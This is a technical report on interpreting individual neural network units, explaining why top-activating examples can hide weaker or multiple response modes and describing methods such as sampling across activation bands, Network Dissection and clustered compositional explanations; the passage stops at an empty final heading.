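# Units with several response modes: what the strongest activations hide and how to find it

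## What a unit's strongest inputs show and what they leave out

A neural network consists of many simple elements called *units*, each of which outputs a number, its *activation*, whenever the network processes an input. In an image classifier, a unit might output 0.1 for a photograph of a beach and 7.4 for a photograph of a dog. To find out what the unit does, researchers have to infer which property of the images produces these numbers. Neuroscientists do the same for a single brain cell, whose activation is its firing rate or a calcium signal that rises when the cell fires.

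*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts any function that turns the network's input into one number as a unit. This includes single neurons, weighted sums of several neurons, and channels of a convolutional network, which are filters applied at every position of an image. A channel produces a grid of numbers for each image, so researchers usually take the grid's mean or maximum as the channel's activation. In a language model, a unit has a separate activation for each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

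### Two ways of describing a unit

The simplest way to describe a unit is to run a dataset through the network, record the unit's activation on every item, and keep the few items with the highest activations. These are the unit's *top-activating examples*. Someone then looks for what they have in common, or asks a language model to describe it.

*Circuit Insights*, a 2025 paper on language models, describes two earlier procedures. One lists the tokens of the top text samples beside their activations, rescaled to a range such as 0 to 10, and earlier work found little gain from using more than five to ten samples. The other stores the 1,000 strongest activations and samples 15 of them. Newer methods often start with the strongest activations too. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), which splits units of vision models into simpler parts, first collects the image regions that activate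 the unit most.

The other way is to make an input instead of finding one. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, called this *activation maximization*; many later authors say feature visualization. They held the trained network fixed and looked for

x* = arg max h(x), over all inputs x with ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h(x) is the unit's activation and ρ fixes the overall size of the input, so that the search cannot raise the activation just by scaling the input up. The search starts from random pixels. At each step a computer works out the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the activation, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it. Then it rescales the image to size ρ and repeats, until the activation stops climbing by much.

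On larger image classifiers, this method alone tends to produce noise, a fine-grained pattern that strongly activates the unit but doesn't look like anything recognisable. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) therefore states the problem as maximising h(x) − R(x). The penalty R(x) grows as x becomes less like a natural image, for instance when neighbouring pixels differ abruptly.

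Researchers can't compute a gradient through a living animal, but they can train a model, called a *digital twin*, to predict the recorded responses of its brain cells. They can then search the model for stimuli that should produce strong responses and show those stimuli to the animal.

### Why both became standard

One reason to look at a unit's strongest inputs is that finding them takes little computation. A single pass through a dataset yields the top examples for every unit in the network, and activation maximization needs even less computation than a dataset search, according to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). The results are also often easy to recognise. A page of fifteen dog photographs, for example, suggests a label in seconds.

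Erhan and colleagues also gave a reason for looking at a unit's strongest inputs. They argued that the pattern to which a unit responds most could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". This holds up well for some units, such as the curve detectors that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied in InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Images that strongly activate one of these units contain curves at the expected angle, and images that moderately activate it contain poorer curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would therefore have the right idea of what the unit detects.

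Synthesised images also help separate what drives a unit from what merely accompanies it, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) explain in *Feature Visualization*. A photograph contains both, but the search puts content in an optimised image because that content raises the activation.

Getting the same image when optimising from different starting points is weak evidence that a unit responds to only one thing. Erhan and colleagues ran the optimisation from nine random starting points per unit and, to their surprise, mostly got the same image. They concluded that a unit's response appeared to have a single peak, which suggested that little would be lost by looking only at that peak. But their networks were small, trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide, and they studied units no higher than the third layer. In an eight-layer classifier, Nguyen and colleagues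 saw no noticeably different kinds of preferred image in layers 1 and 2, but increasingly different kinds from layer 3 upwards. They also found units for which the optimisation ended at the same subject (a yellow dog, in one case) even when it started from images as different as a photocopier and a truck.

### How small the top is

The validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, holds 50,000 images. Suppose we sort them by one unit's activation, from lowest to highest. A *quantile* is the activation below which a given fraction of the images fall. Half fall below the 0.5 quantile, and 99% fall below the 0.99 quantile, which leaves 500 images above it. The top 15 images are 0.03% of the data, so they lie above the 0.9997 quantile, and the other 49,985 lie below it.

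According to Oikarinen and Weng (2024) in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, MILAN, a method that automatically describes units, uses only a unit's top 15 images, while CLIP-Dissect, a similar method, uses the top 100, or 0.2% of the ImageNet validation set. That set has 1,000 classes with about 50 images each. A unit that detected one class perfectly could fill a list of 15 with less than a third of that class's images, leaving no room for anything else it responds to.

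A unit's *response distribution* is the full set of its 50,000 activations. An *activation band* is the part of that distribution between two stated quantiles or two stated activation values. For example, the band from the 0.90 to the 0.95 quantile contains 2,500 images. Quantiles give the rank of an activation but not its size, so the image at the 0.95 quantile may activate the unit nearly as much as the top-ranked image, or hardly at all. Quantiles also depend on the dataset. An activation that was rare on ImageNet may be ordinary on a collection of pet photographs.

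### Three ways to be misled

**A unit's strongest inputs may be of several kinds.** Bağcı and colleagues show a unit from the last layer of DINOv2, a large vision model, for which the most strongly activating images have no subject in common. They illustrate the problem with a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. Anyone who writes a single label for such a list will either name the most common subject and drop the rest, or choose an abstraction that covers all of them and much else.

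**A unit's strongest activations may come from one kind of input while other kinds produce weaker ones.** In ResNet-50, another image classifier, Oikarinen and Weng found that unit 136 in the last block of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The fifteen images with the highest activations would suggest the label "skiing" and look entirely coherent. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) gives a similar example from a language model, a unit whose example texts lean towards world news near the lower boundary of its activations and towards science and technology near the upper one, though the activation ranges of different topics can overlap.

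This error is harder to notice than a mixed list, because nothing in the list looks wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues write that perhaps the most common way to grade a description is to show people highly activating inputs and ask whether the description fits. This check also misses the error, because raters who see only skiers will approve "skiing" without learning that the unit also responds to dogs.

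**A synthesised image may blend kinds that never occur together.** A unit for bell peppers has to respond to both red and green ones, and nothing in the optimisation specifies which to draw. Different areas of the picture may then develop towards different kinds, producing a mixture of colours, scales and object parts that no photograph would contain. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the blending by starting each optimisation from an average of similar images.

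Optimisation can also go wrong in the opposite direction and settle on only one kind of input. *Feature Visualization* gives an example from InceptionV1, where the synthesised image for one unit had eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the optimisation had to produce several different images, some had no eyes. The unit responded mostly to the texture of fur, and one of its dataset examples was a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

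### Modes, facets and unrelated meanings

A *response mode* is a distinct kind of input to which a unit responds. Skiing scenes and dog-like animals are two response modes of unit 136. Modes are defined by the content of the inputs, so a mode need not form a separate peak in a histogram of activations. Two modes of similar strength can overlap and form a single smooth slope.

Some units have several modes that all correspond to the same concept. Nguyen and colleagues examined the "grocery store" unit in CaffeNet, an image classifier with one output unit per ImageNet class. The unit responds to rows of produce, to a scene with a cashier, and to the front of the shop seen from the car park. These pictures share hardly any shapes or colours, but they all show a grocery store. A response mode that corresponds to one appearance of the concept a unit detects is a *facet*, and a unit whose modes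 are all facets of one concept is a *multifaceted unit*. Human brains contain cells of this sort. The best-known one responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry in costume and also to her printed name.

Other units have response modes that are unrelated to one another. These are called *polysemantic units*, from the Greek for "many meanings". In InceptionV1, for example, unit 55 of the layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Some modes of a polysemantic unit can still be related. Without the cars, this unit's responses to cat faces and cat legs would pass for facets of one concept. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines polysemantic units as a special case of multifaceted units, but in this report the two terms are mutually exclusive.

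Such units may be common. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites 2020 work by Geva and colleagues, in which units of a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. For a layer, this means more features than units. A feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a car", and each feature corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of activation across the layer. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with the others, and a measurement of one feature then includes some of the rest. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, this overlap causes little error. The paper demonstrated superposition in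 small artificial networks and left open how much of the result carries over to real ones.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* why "polysemantic" and "in superposition" mean different things. Suppose a layer of two units stores just two features. A car raises both units equally, and a cat raises the first unit and lowers the second by the same amount. The two directions are at right angles, so the features are not in superposition, but the first unit still responds to both cats and cars. A polysemantic unit is therefore compatible with superposition but does not prove it.

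### The order of work

A fuller description of a unit takes eight steps, each with its own question.

1. Record the unit's activation on every input in a dataset and look at the shape of the distribution. How often does the unit respond, and how strongly?
2. Draw examples from activation bands across the whole range and label them. Does the content change on the way down from the top?
3. Examine the weak, zero and negative activations. Which inputs leave the unit at rest, and which push it below its baseline?
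4. Cluster the inputs that activate the unit, so that similar ones fall into the same group. How many response modes are there?
5. Synthesise a separate image for each mode. What in those inputs drives the unit?
6. Compare the modes with one another. Are they facets of one concept, or unrelated?
7. Apply *ablation*: replace the unit's activation, usually by zero, and measure how the network's output changes. Which activation levels make a difference to the output?
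8. Write a description of the whole range and score it on inputs that played no part in writing it. How well does it predict the unit's activation?

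## Recording the full response distribution and reading its shape

Recording a unit's response distribution takes one pass over a dataset. The distribution's shape depends on choices made before plotting, so two people who study the same unit can get very different histograms.

### How many numbers to keep per input

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), an early method for labelling units automatically, records the whole grid of activations that a convolutional channel outputs for each image. It pools the activations from every position in every image and sets a threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed. For a dataset of 50,000 images and a 7 by 7 grid, 12,250 of the 2.45 million positions lie above the threshold. These could be all 49 positions in each of 250 images, or one position in each of 12,250 images. The distribution over positions can look the same in both cases,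 so it doesn't show how many images produced the strong responses.

The alternative is to keep one number per image. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, call the function that turns the grid into one number a *summary function*. The mean and the maximum can rank images in opposite orders. Suppose a small bird in one photograph drives one of the 49 positions to 9.8 and the others stay at 0. That photograph has a maximum of 9.8 and a mean of 0.2. A photograph of grass that drives every position to 1 has a maximum and a mean of 1.

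*Summit* (2019), a system for visualising image classifiers, summarises each channel by its maximum because the mean may dampen the channels that matter. CLIP-Dissect uses the mean, although any function with a single output would work. Oikarinen and Weng later gave a good reason for using the mean in the last block of a ResNet. The next layer averages each channel over the whole image, so the rest of the network receives only the mean. This doesn't apply to earlier layers, where the following layer receives the full grid. Oikarinen and Weng list the loss of location in those layers as a limitation of their method.

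The summary function also changes the shape of the histogram. If the 49 positions contained only independent noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their mean would vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/7, and their maximum would average about 2.2. Neighbouring positions in a real network are correlated, so the effect is weaker, but taking the maximum still tends to shift most of the distribution to the right, while taking the mean narrows it.

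In a language model, you can record a unit's activation as one number per token or one number per text. If you keep the highest token activation in each text, longer texts have more chances of a high value because they contain more tokens.

### Before or after the nonlinearity

Most units add up their inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and then pass the sum through a fixed curve, the *nonlinearity*. In many image classifiers this curve is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. If a unit's sums over many inputs form a bell curve centred on 0, the ReLU turns the left half into a spike at 0 and leaves the right half unchanged.

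GPT-2, an older language model, uses a smoother curve called GELU, which multiplies the sum x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. GELU leaves a sum of 3 almost unchanged but turns a sum of −3 into −0.004. The lowest possible output, about −0.17, comes from a sum near −0.75, so the inputs with the lowest outputs are not the ones with the lowest sums. Differences among strongly negative sums almost disappear in the outputs. Studying negative responses therefore requires recording the sums themselves.

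### The choice of dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that the dataset can change what a unit seems to mean. BERT is a language model that turns each token of a sentence into a vector. Its units, and weighted sums of them, can appear to encode one simple concept when they encode something far more complex.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to the usual collections of text, which each cover only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Suppose a unit responds to both recipes and football reports. Its top examples would all be recipes in a collection of cookery writing and all be match reports in a collection of sports news. A researcher with only one of the collections would have a clear, plausible label and no reason to doubt it.

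A more varied dataset should help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a large body of text assembled from many smaller collections, and found that each unit's top examples came from at least two of them. Two is not many, and the paper notes that the illusion could still occur, for instance if a unit reached its maximum only in natural-language text. The study also covered only units that predict a particular next token, which were expected to behave more consistently than most.

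The dataset matters in vision too. The output units of an image classifier are a convenient test because each unit's correct label is its class name. With CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng labelled the output units of ResNet-50 from a list of 20,000 common words and measured how similar each label was to the class name, where 1 means identical. The similarity averaged 0.53 when they recorded the units on ImageNet photographs. With the same word list, it averaged 0.37 on the small pictures of CIFAR-100 and 0.39 on Broden, the collection Bau and colleagues built for Network Dissection. Using ImageNet and Broden together did no better than ImageNet alone.

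A unit can receive different labels on different datasets without having several response modes. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) applied Network Dissection to the same units with two collections of photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 units that responded strongly, 69 received very different labels from the two collections. If these 69 units had two modes, they should have responded strongly to both concepts, but only 7 did. A response counted as strong if the area where the unit was active and the area showing the concept overlapped by more than 4% of their combined area. Most of the disagreement therefore came from something other than units with two modes.

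A dataset can also contain too few relevant inputs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) studied the units of *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rebuild a language model's activations with only a few units active at a time. Fewer than 60 units were nonzero at once, so in an autoencoder with 16,000 units, the average unit is zero on more than 99.6% of tokens. About 10% of the units in one such autoencoder fired fewer than 200 times on the text sample, leaving few values from which to draw their distributions.

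### What to plot

An ordinary histogram shows the bulk of the inputs and little else. If the tallest bin holds 200,000 inputs, a bin with 200 is only a tenth of a millimetre high on a plot 10 centimetres tall. On a logarithmic axis, each equal step up multiplies the count by ten, so the smaller bin reaches a little over two steps and the taller one a little over five, which makes both easy to see.

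After a ReLU, the zeros form one enormous bin, so it is better to report their share as a number and plot only the nonzero values. For each channel, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) computed two such shares in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*: the average share of grid positions that are zero, and the share of images for which the whole grid is zero. A unit that responds to a small, common object will be zero at most positions but zero everywhere in only a few images. Neither share was strongly related to how easily people could interpret the unit.

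A few quantiles can summarise the upper end of the distribution. For a standard normal distribution, the 0.95, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 quantiles are 1.6, 2.3, 3.1 and 3.7. A jump between neighbouring quantiles that is much larger than these gaps suggests a group of inputs outside the bulk of the distribution, although the outermost quantiles are estimated from very few inputs.

Two more numbers summarise the shape. The *skew* is the average cubed difference between an activation and the mean, with differences measured in standard deviations. It is positive when the distribution has a long right side. The *kurtosis* uses the fourth power instead. It is 3 for a bell curve and larger when extreme values are more common, in which case the distribution has *heavy tails*.

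In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) computed the skew and kurtosis of each unit's values before the GELU, over 100 million tokens. They compared five versions of the same model, trained from different random seeds. They called a unit universal if the other versions contained units that responded to the same inputs, measured as a correlation at least 0.5 above a random baseline. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 units qualified. These units had very high skew and kurtosis. Their pre-GELU values were usually negative and occasionally very positive, as expected of a unit that responds only when one specific feature is present. The other units typically had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a bell curve.

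A heavy tail is a useful hint that a unit has a single meaning, but it isn't proof, because a unit can respond rarely and strongly to two unrelated things and have a tail just as heavy. A bell curve doesn't prove that a unit responds to nothing in particular, because the sum of many small independent contributions is roughly a bell curve, however meaningful each one is.

### A worked example with two kinds of input

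Suppose a unit processes a million inputs. A thousand are of kind A and have a mean activation of 10, 20,000 are of kind B and have a mean of 6, and the remaining 979,000 have a mean of 0. Within each group, the activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This is a simplification, but a plausible one, since *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports a skew near 0 and a kurtosis of 3.7 to 3.9 for GPT-2's activations on inputs that share a concept.

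The 100 inputs with the highest activations are all of kind A. The top 20,000 contain all 1,000 inputs of kind A and about 19,000 of kind B. Anyone who looks only at the top 100 misses kind B, which is twenty times as common as kind A.

The histogram gives only a weak hint of the two kinds of input. In bins of width 0.5, the bin centred on 9 should hold 169 inputs and the bin centred on 10 should hold 199, so there is a slight dip between them. The tallest bin, at 0, holds about 193,000, so on a linear axis 10 centimetres tall the dip is less than 0.02 millimetres deep. A logarithmic axis makes it visible, but a bin with an expected count of 169 varies by about 13 from one sample to the next, so a second million inputs might not show the dip.

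Now give kind B a standard deviation of 2 and leave everything else alone.

| | B has standard deviation 1 | B has standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | all A | about 5 A, 10 B |
| Top 100 | all A | about half A, half B |
| Top 20,000 | 1,000 A, about 19,000 B | 1,000 A, about 18,400 B, 600 others |
| Inputs in the bins at 8.5, 9, 9.5 and 10 | 250, 169, 184, 199 | 980, 771, 608, 470 |
| 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 quantiles | 6.1, 8.6, 11.3 | 6.3, 10.0, 11.6 |

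The dip has vanished. The counts only fall from 6 upwards, and nothing in the curve separates A from B. The top list is now mixed, however, because B's wider spread puts some of its 20,000 inputs above most of A. B makes up two thirds of the top 15, half of the top 100 and over 90% of the top 20,000. A reader of the list would learn that there are two kinds of input but would badly misjudge how common each is and how strongly each usually activates the unit.

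In both versions, the jump from about 1.9 at the 0.95 quantile to more than 6 at the 0.99 quantile shows a group outside the bulk. But neither the quantiles nor the skew and kurtosis show that this group contains two kinds of input. In the first version, the skew is 2.1 and the kurtosis is 12.6. If 21,000 inputs of a single kind replaced A and B, with the same overall mean and spread as the two together, the skew would be 2.0 and the kurtosis 12.2, so no one could tell the two units apart from these summary numbers.

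Neither the histogram nor the list of top activations is enough to find a unit's response modes. The histogram can show that some responses lie outside the bulk, but someone still has to look at the inputs that produced them, and at more than the first hundred.

### When every histogram has one peak

Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the activation distributions of real units because such peaks could have affected their experiments. Participants studied images from the extreme ends of a unit's distribution and then judged images from less extreme levels, such as the 95th percentile. If the images that activated the unit most strongly formed a small peak of their own, participants would have studied one kind of input and judged another.

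They picked 15 units of GoogLeNet at random, divided each unit's activations by its largest absolute activation so that every value lay between −1 and 1, and plotted the distributions. All 15 distributions had a single peak, or mode, and a smoothly tapering tail. From this they concluded that the images in the harder questions belonged to the same mode as the images that activated the unit most strongly, and that the unit should therefore behave similarly on both.

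The plots are good evidence against the idea that a typical unit has a large peak at rest and a pronounced second peak for the thing it detects. They are weaker evidence about unusual units, because if 18% of GoogLeNet's units had several peaks, a random sample of 15 would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

A very small peak could also escape notice. In the second version of the worked example, kind B still forms a hump at 6, but it is only a hundredth as high as the main peak, so on a linear axis it would look like part of a smooth tail.

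Inferring one kind of behaviour from one peak is harder to defend. In the worked example, A and B share a single slope although they have nothing in common. GoogLeNet, or InceptionV1, also contains the unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. That unit may well have a histogram with one peak, like the 15 units in the sample.

Averaging a channel's activations over an image also makes a single peak more likely. Zimmermann and colleagues describe each channel by the mean of its grid. Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 at every position that shows a dog and 0 elsewhere. A dog that fills half the photograph gives a mean of 5, and a dog that fills a tenth of it gives a mean of 1. The activations at single positions would form a sharp peak at 10 for dogs, but the means spread over a wide range and overlap with those from whatever else activates the channel.

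Oikarinen and Weng also used the mean when they found that unit 136 in ResNet-50 responds to skiing scenes and dog-like animals. They divided the activation range into slices and checked which image classes fell into each one, because the shape of a histogram doesn't show which classes are present.

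## Sampling and labelling examples across the activation range

To see which inputs produce each part of a unit's response distribution, a researcher divides the activation range into bands and draws random examples from each one. Someone then labels the examples by content, without knowing which band they came from, and the researcher plots the share of each label in every band. If the unit has a single response mode, one label should dominate the top bands and become less common in lower ones. If it has a second, weaker mode, another label should become common where the first becomes rare.

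The researcher has to draw examples at random within each activation band because the strongest examples in a band mostly resemble those in the band above. The labeller must not know which band an example came from, because someone who knows that a blurry picture came from the top band will be tempted to find the expected subject in it. Finding rarer modes takes more examples. If one kind of input makes up 5% of a band, a random sample of 20 will miss it 36% of the time, and a sample of 60 will miss it 5% of the time.

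### Bands of equal count and bands of equal width

Bands of equal count each contain the same number of inputs, so their boundaries are quantiles. PRISM, a 2025 method for language models, also samples by percentile. Bands of equal width each cover an equally wide span of activation values, however many inputs fall into them.

The choice of bands matters a lot for rare inputs. In the first version of the earlier worked example, a million inputs included 1,000 of kind A, centred on an activation of 10, and 20,000 of kind B, centred on 6. Ten bands of equal count hold 100,000 inputs each. The top band contains all of A, all of B and 79,000 others, so A makes up only 1% of it, and a random sample of 20 inputs from that band has an 82% chance of including no A. The other nine bands contain almost only inputs that the unit doesn't respond to.

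Bands of width 2 separate A and B much better.

| Band | Inputs | A's share of the band | B's share of the band | Share of all B inputs that fall in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 467,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 to 4 | 22,700 | 0% | 2% | 2.3% |
| 4 to 6 | 9,580 | 0% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| 6 to 8 | 9,570 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 47.7% |
| 8 to 10 | 930 | 51% | 49% | 2.3% |
| 10 to 12 | 480 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

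With equal-width bands, the highest bands contain few inputs, so filling them can require a very large dataset. A single extreme activation also stretches the range and leaves several bands nearly empty. Quantiles that get closer together towards the top are a reasonable compromise. In this example, the band from the 0.99 to the 0.999 quantile is 99% B, and the inputs above the 0.999 quantile are about 91% A.

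### Share of a band and share of a concept

The last two columns of the table answer different questions. In the band from 8 to 10, 49% of the inputs are of kind B, but only 2.3% of all B inputs fall in that band. Bayes' rule connects the two numbers:

P(band | label) = P(label | band) × P(band) / P(label).

The usual plot shows P(label | band), the fraction of examples in each activation band that have a given label. With bands of equal width, P(band) can differ by a factor of a thousand between the middle and the top, so the plot doesn't show where most examples of a concept lie. In classifier terms, it shows the unit's precision but not its recall.

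Small labelling errors make recall especially hard to measure. Suppose a unit responds strongly to 1,000 images, 900 of which show a curve, and weakly or not at all to a million images without curves. If the labeller mistakenly sees a curve in 1% of that million, the labels will include 10,000 false curves as well as the 900 real ones, and the unit will appear to miss 92% of curves.

### A curve detector at every level

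*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) applies this procedure to unit 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1, which responds to curves at one orientation. The unit's values before the ReLU average about −200 and are positive in only 11% of cases. Above zero, higher values become exponentially rarer.

Nick Cammarata divided the unit's range into bands 100 activation units wide and drew the same number of images at random from each. Without seeing their activations, he labelled more than 800 images by hand, using four labels: "curve", "imperfect curve" (for example, too flat or at a slightly wrong angle), "unrelated" for images with no curve, and "opposing curve" for curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The labels separated cleanly by activation, and the curves gradually became poorer as activation fell, as in *Zoom In*.

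Some images labelled "unrelated" had still activated the unit. To see what in these images drove the response, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied the activation of each unit in the previous layer by its weight into the curve detector. Many of the images contained faint curves. By then, Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions.

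This is a plausible explanation, but the second look wasn't blind. Someone who already believes that a unit detects curves will find it easy to see curves in the leftover images. The blind labels are stronger evidence, but they are least reliable in the weak bands, where an error has the largest effect on recall. Most of the images labelled as curves fell where the unit was weakly active or silent. Cammarata and colleagues attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves, and chose not to publish a recall figure.

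They instead measured how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's average activation, so an activation of 500 counts as much as ten activations of 50. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. Weak responses to miscellaneous images add up quickly, which can keep this share low even for a curve detector. In the worked example above, after a ReLU, A would contribute 2% of the total activation, B 23% and the other inputs 75%. The remaining 45% of the curve detector's activation came from images without a labelled curve, so the case against a weak second mode depends mainly on the faint curves found afterwards.

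### A unit whose content changes with its activation

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of plot for units of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. They divided the range between the lowest and highest activations into bands of equal width and drew a fixed number of images from each. They had to check millions of images to fill the most extreme bands. The labeller first looked through the images to choose categories, guided by a hypothesis about the unit, and then sorted the images blind. Blinding prevents bias in the sorting but not in the choice of categories, so an unexpected mode could go unnoticed in a broad category.

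Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images for a unit that responds to Donald Trump. Of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, more than 90% were related to him. At lower levels, the unit also responded to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. To get some idea of recall, they also searched the internet for pictures of eleven people giving a speech and compared the unit's activations for each person. Starting from categories in this way avoids the shortage of examples in the upper activation bands, although pictures from a search engine may not be typical of those a model usually processes.

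For an East Africa unit, labels for more than 400 images showed that flags, country names and other national symbols dominated the strongest activations, while medium activations seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people pictured. Goh and colleagues wrote that this was the first unit they had studied closely with such a distinct change between medium and strong activations. They suggested that this happens because any photograph of people provides weak evidence about a region, whereas a flag provides strong evidence but appears in few photographs.

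Medium activations were much more common than strong ones. A description based on the top examples would therefore miss what usually activates the unit and hide the link with ethnicity from anyone checking the model for bias. The study can't show how common such units are, because the team selected the units by hand.

Labelling was also slow. The plots for three units took more than 1,500 labelled images, or about 500 per unit. The layer studied has about 2,560 units, so covering all of them would take roughly 1.3 million labels.

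### Automatic labels from annotated pixels

Network Dissection, the method by Bau and colleagues, avoids this work by using images in which people have already marked the pixels that show each concept. Oikarinen and Weng describe how it labels a unit:

1. Set the top-0.5% threshold described earlier, which papers often write as 0.005.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation grid to the size of the image and mark every pixel above the threshold. Call the marked area M.
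3. For each concept, compare M with L, the area where people marked the concept. The overlap score, or *intersection over union*, is Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|, with both sums running over all images.
4. Take the concept with the highest score. If the score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 3,000 pixels, and the two areas share 800. Together they cover 3,200 pixels, so the score is 0.25.

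The threshold limits which concepts can score highly. M covers only about 0.5% of the pixels, so a concept that covers 5% of them can't score above 0.1, and one that covers more than 12.5% can't reach 0.04 even if it contains all of M. So besides ignoring 99.5% of the activations, the method favours concepts that cover few pixels.

Compositional Explanations, which Mu and Andreas introduced in 2020, keeps the threshold but labels units with logical formulas such as "street AND NOT car". There are too many formulas to test them all, so the method uses a *beam search*. It scores single concepts, keeps the best few, extends each with another concept using AND, OR or AND NOT, and again keeps the best few. A formula such as "dog OR violin" can describe a unit with several response modes. But longer formulas can raise the score without describing the unit better, and most formulas in practice use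 OR.

### One formula for each band

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the method to the whole activation range. They first lowered the threshold in steps from the top 0.5% to the top 50% for 100 randomly chosen units, and found that colours became more common among the labels and objects less common. A larger M would favour concepts that cover large areas, but La Rosa and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the change, because colours and objects cover areas of similar size in their dataset. Bands of equal size at the top and bottom of the range also gave different kinds of label.

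Clustered Compositional Explanations, a method by La Rosa and colleagues, splits all of a unit's nonzero activations into five groups with *k-means*. This algorithm places five centres on the number line, assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The lowest and highest activations in each group become the limits of a band. The method then searches for the formula that best matches each band. Checking formulas for a single band used to take about an hour per unit. La Rosa and colleagues reduced this to less than two minutes by estimating an upper limit on each formula's score and skipping formulas that couldn't score highest.

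They preferred k-means to quantiles because a quantile boundary may split a group of activations that belong to the same concept. K-means can also split a concept, because it uses only the activation values and not the images. It will also group cars with cats if they produce equally strong activations. Clustering activation values is a way to choose bands, but it doesn't replace clustering the inputs themselves.

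La Rosa and colleagues tested the method mainly on the last layer of ResNet18, an image classifier trained to recognise places. In the lowest band, the best formula was often a list of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few formulas recurred across many units. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, every band of every unit got labels of this kind. They concluded that these are *default labels*, which the search returns when activations have nothing to do with the content of the image, rather than signs that the units detect colours at low activations.

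They counted the default labels for 128 randomly chosen units in ResNet18 and in DenseNet161, where the layer they examined has no ReLU.

| Share of units with a default label | Band 1 (lowest) | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, with ReLU | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet161, without ReLU | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

In DenseNet161, the network without a ReLU, activations near zero fall in the middle bands, which also received most of the default labels. So activations near zero usually carry no specific content, but the most negative activations usually do, since their band received a default label for only 5% of units.

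The untrained networks are the most useful part of the study, because the overlap scores would have been misleading without them. In ResNet18, the average score fell steadily from 0.27 in the lowest band to 0.09 in the highest, so the least informative labels had the best scores. Chance can produce a score near 0.27 when the band and the label both cover large areas. If a band covers a random 35% of the image's pixels and a label covers half of the image, the expected score is about 0.26.

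*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), which presents the same method, claims that its labels are better across all bands and that their quality gives no reason to ignore the lower activations. That conclusion is too generous for the lowest band but easier to defend for bands 3 and 4, which scored 0.12 and 0.10 on average and almost never received default labels. Compositional Explanations, which labels only the top 0.5% of activations, averaged 0.08.

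### General labels below, specific labels above

In layers with a ReLU, La Rosa and colleagues also noticed what they call *progressive specialization*. Lower activation bands tend to match general concepts such as sky or building, and higher bands match more specific objects. Unit 455 of ResNet18, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. The bands are also related spatially, with lower activations surrounding the object that produces the highest ones.

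Part of this pattern may come from enlarging the activation grid. The last layer of such a network has a coarse grid, and a common way to enlarge it is to interpolate between grid positions. If one position has an activation of 10 and its neighbour has 0, the pixels between them get intermediate values. Each strong response is then surrounded by a ring of medium activations, which covers whatever is around the object. A unit that responds to windmills but not to sky would therefore get the label "sky" in its middle bands. Repeating the analysis without enlarging the grid, or on photographs of sky with no windmill, would show how much of the pattern remains.

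### From 31% to 85%

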